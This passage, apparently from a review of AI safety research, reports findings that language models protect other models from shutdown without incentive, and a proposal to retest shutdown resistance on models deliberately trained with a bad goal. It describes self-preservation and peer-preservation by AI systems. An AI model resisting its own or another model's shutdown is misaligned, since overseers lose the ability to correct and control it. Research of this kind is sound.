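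Self-interest can't explain every case either. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* discusses findings that models protect other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. The protecting model gains nothing for itself, and it may have no task that the other model's survival would help. Possible explanations include sympathy learned from human text and imitation of stories about loyal machines.

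Nearly all of these experiments put the goal in the prompt, where researchers can easily change or delete it. A goal from training would remain after they deleted the instructions, and it might produce more resistance. Biyani and colleagues therefore propose repeating their shutdown tests on models deliberately trained to have a bad goal. Researchers would then know at least one of each model's goals before the test.
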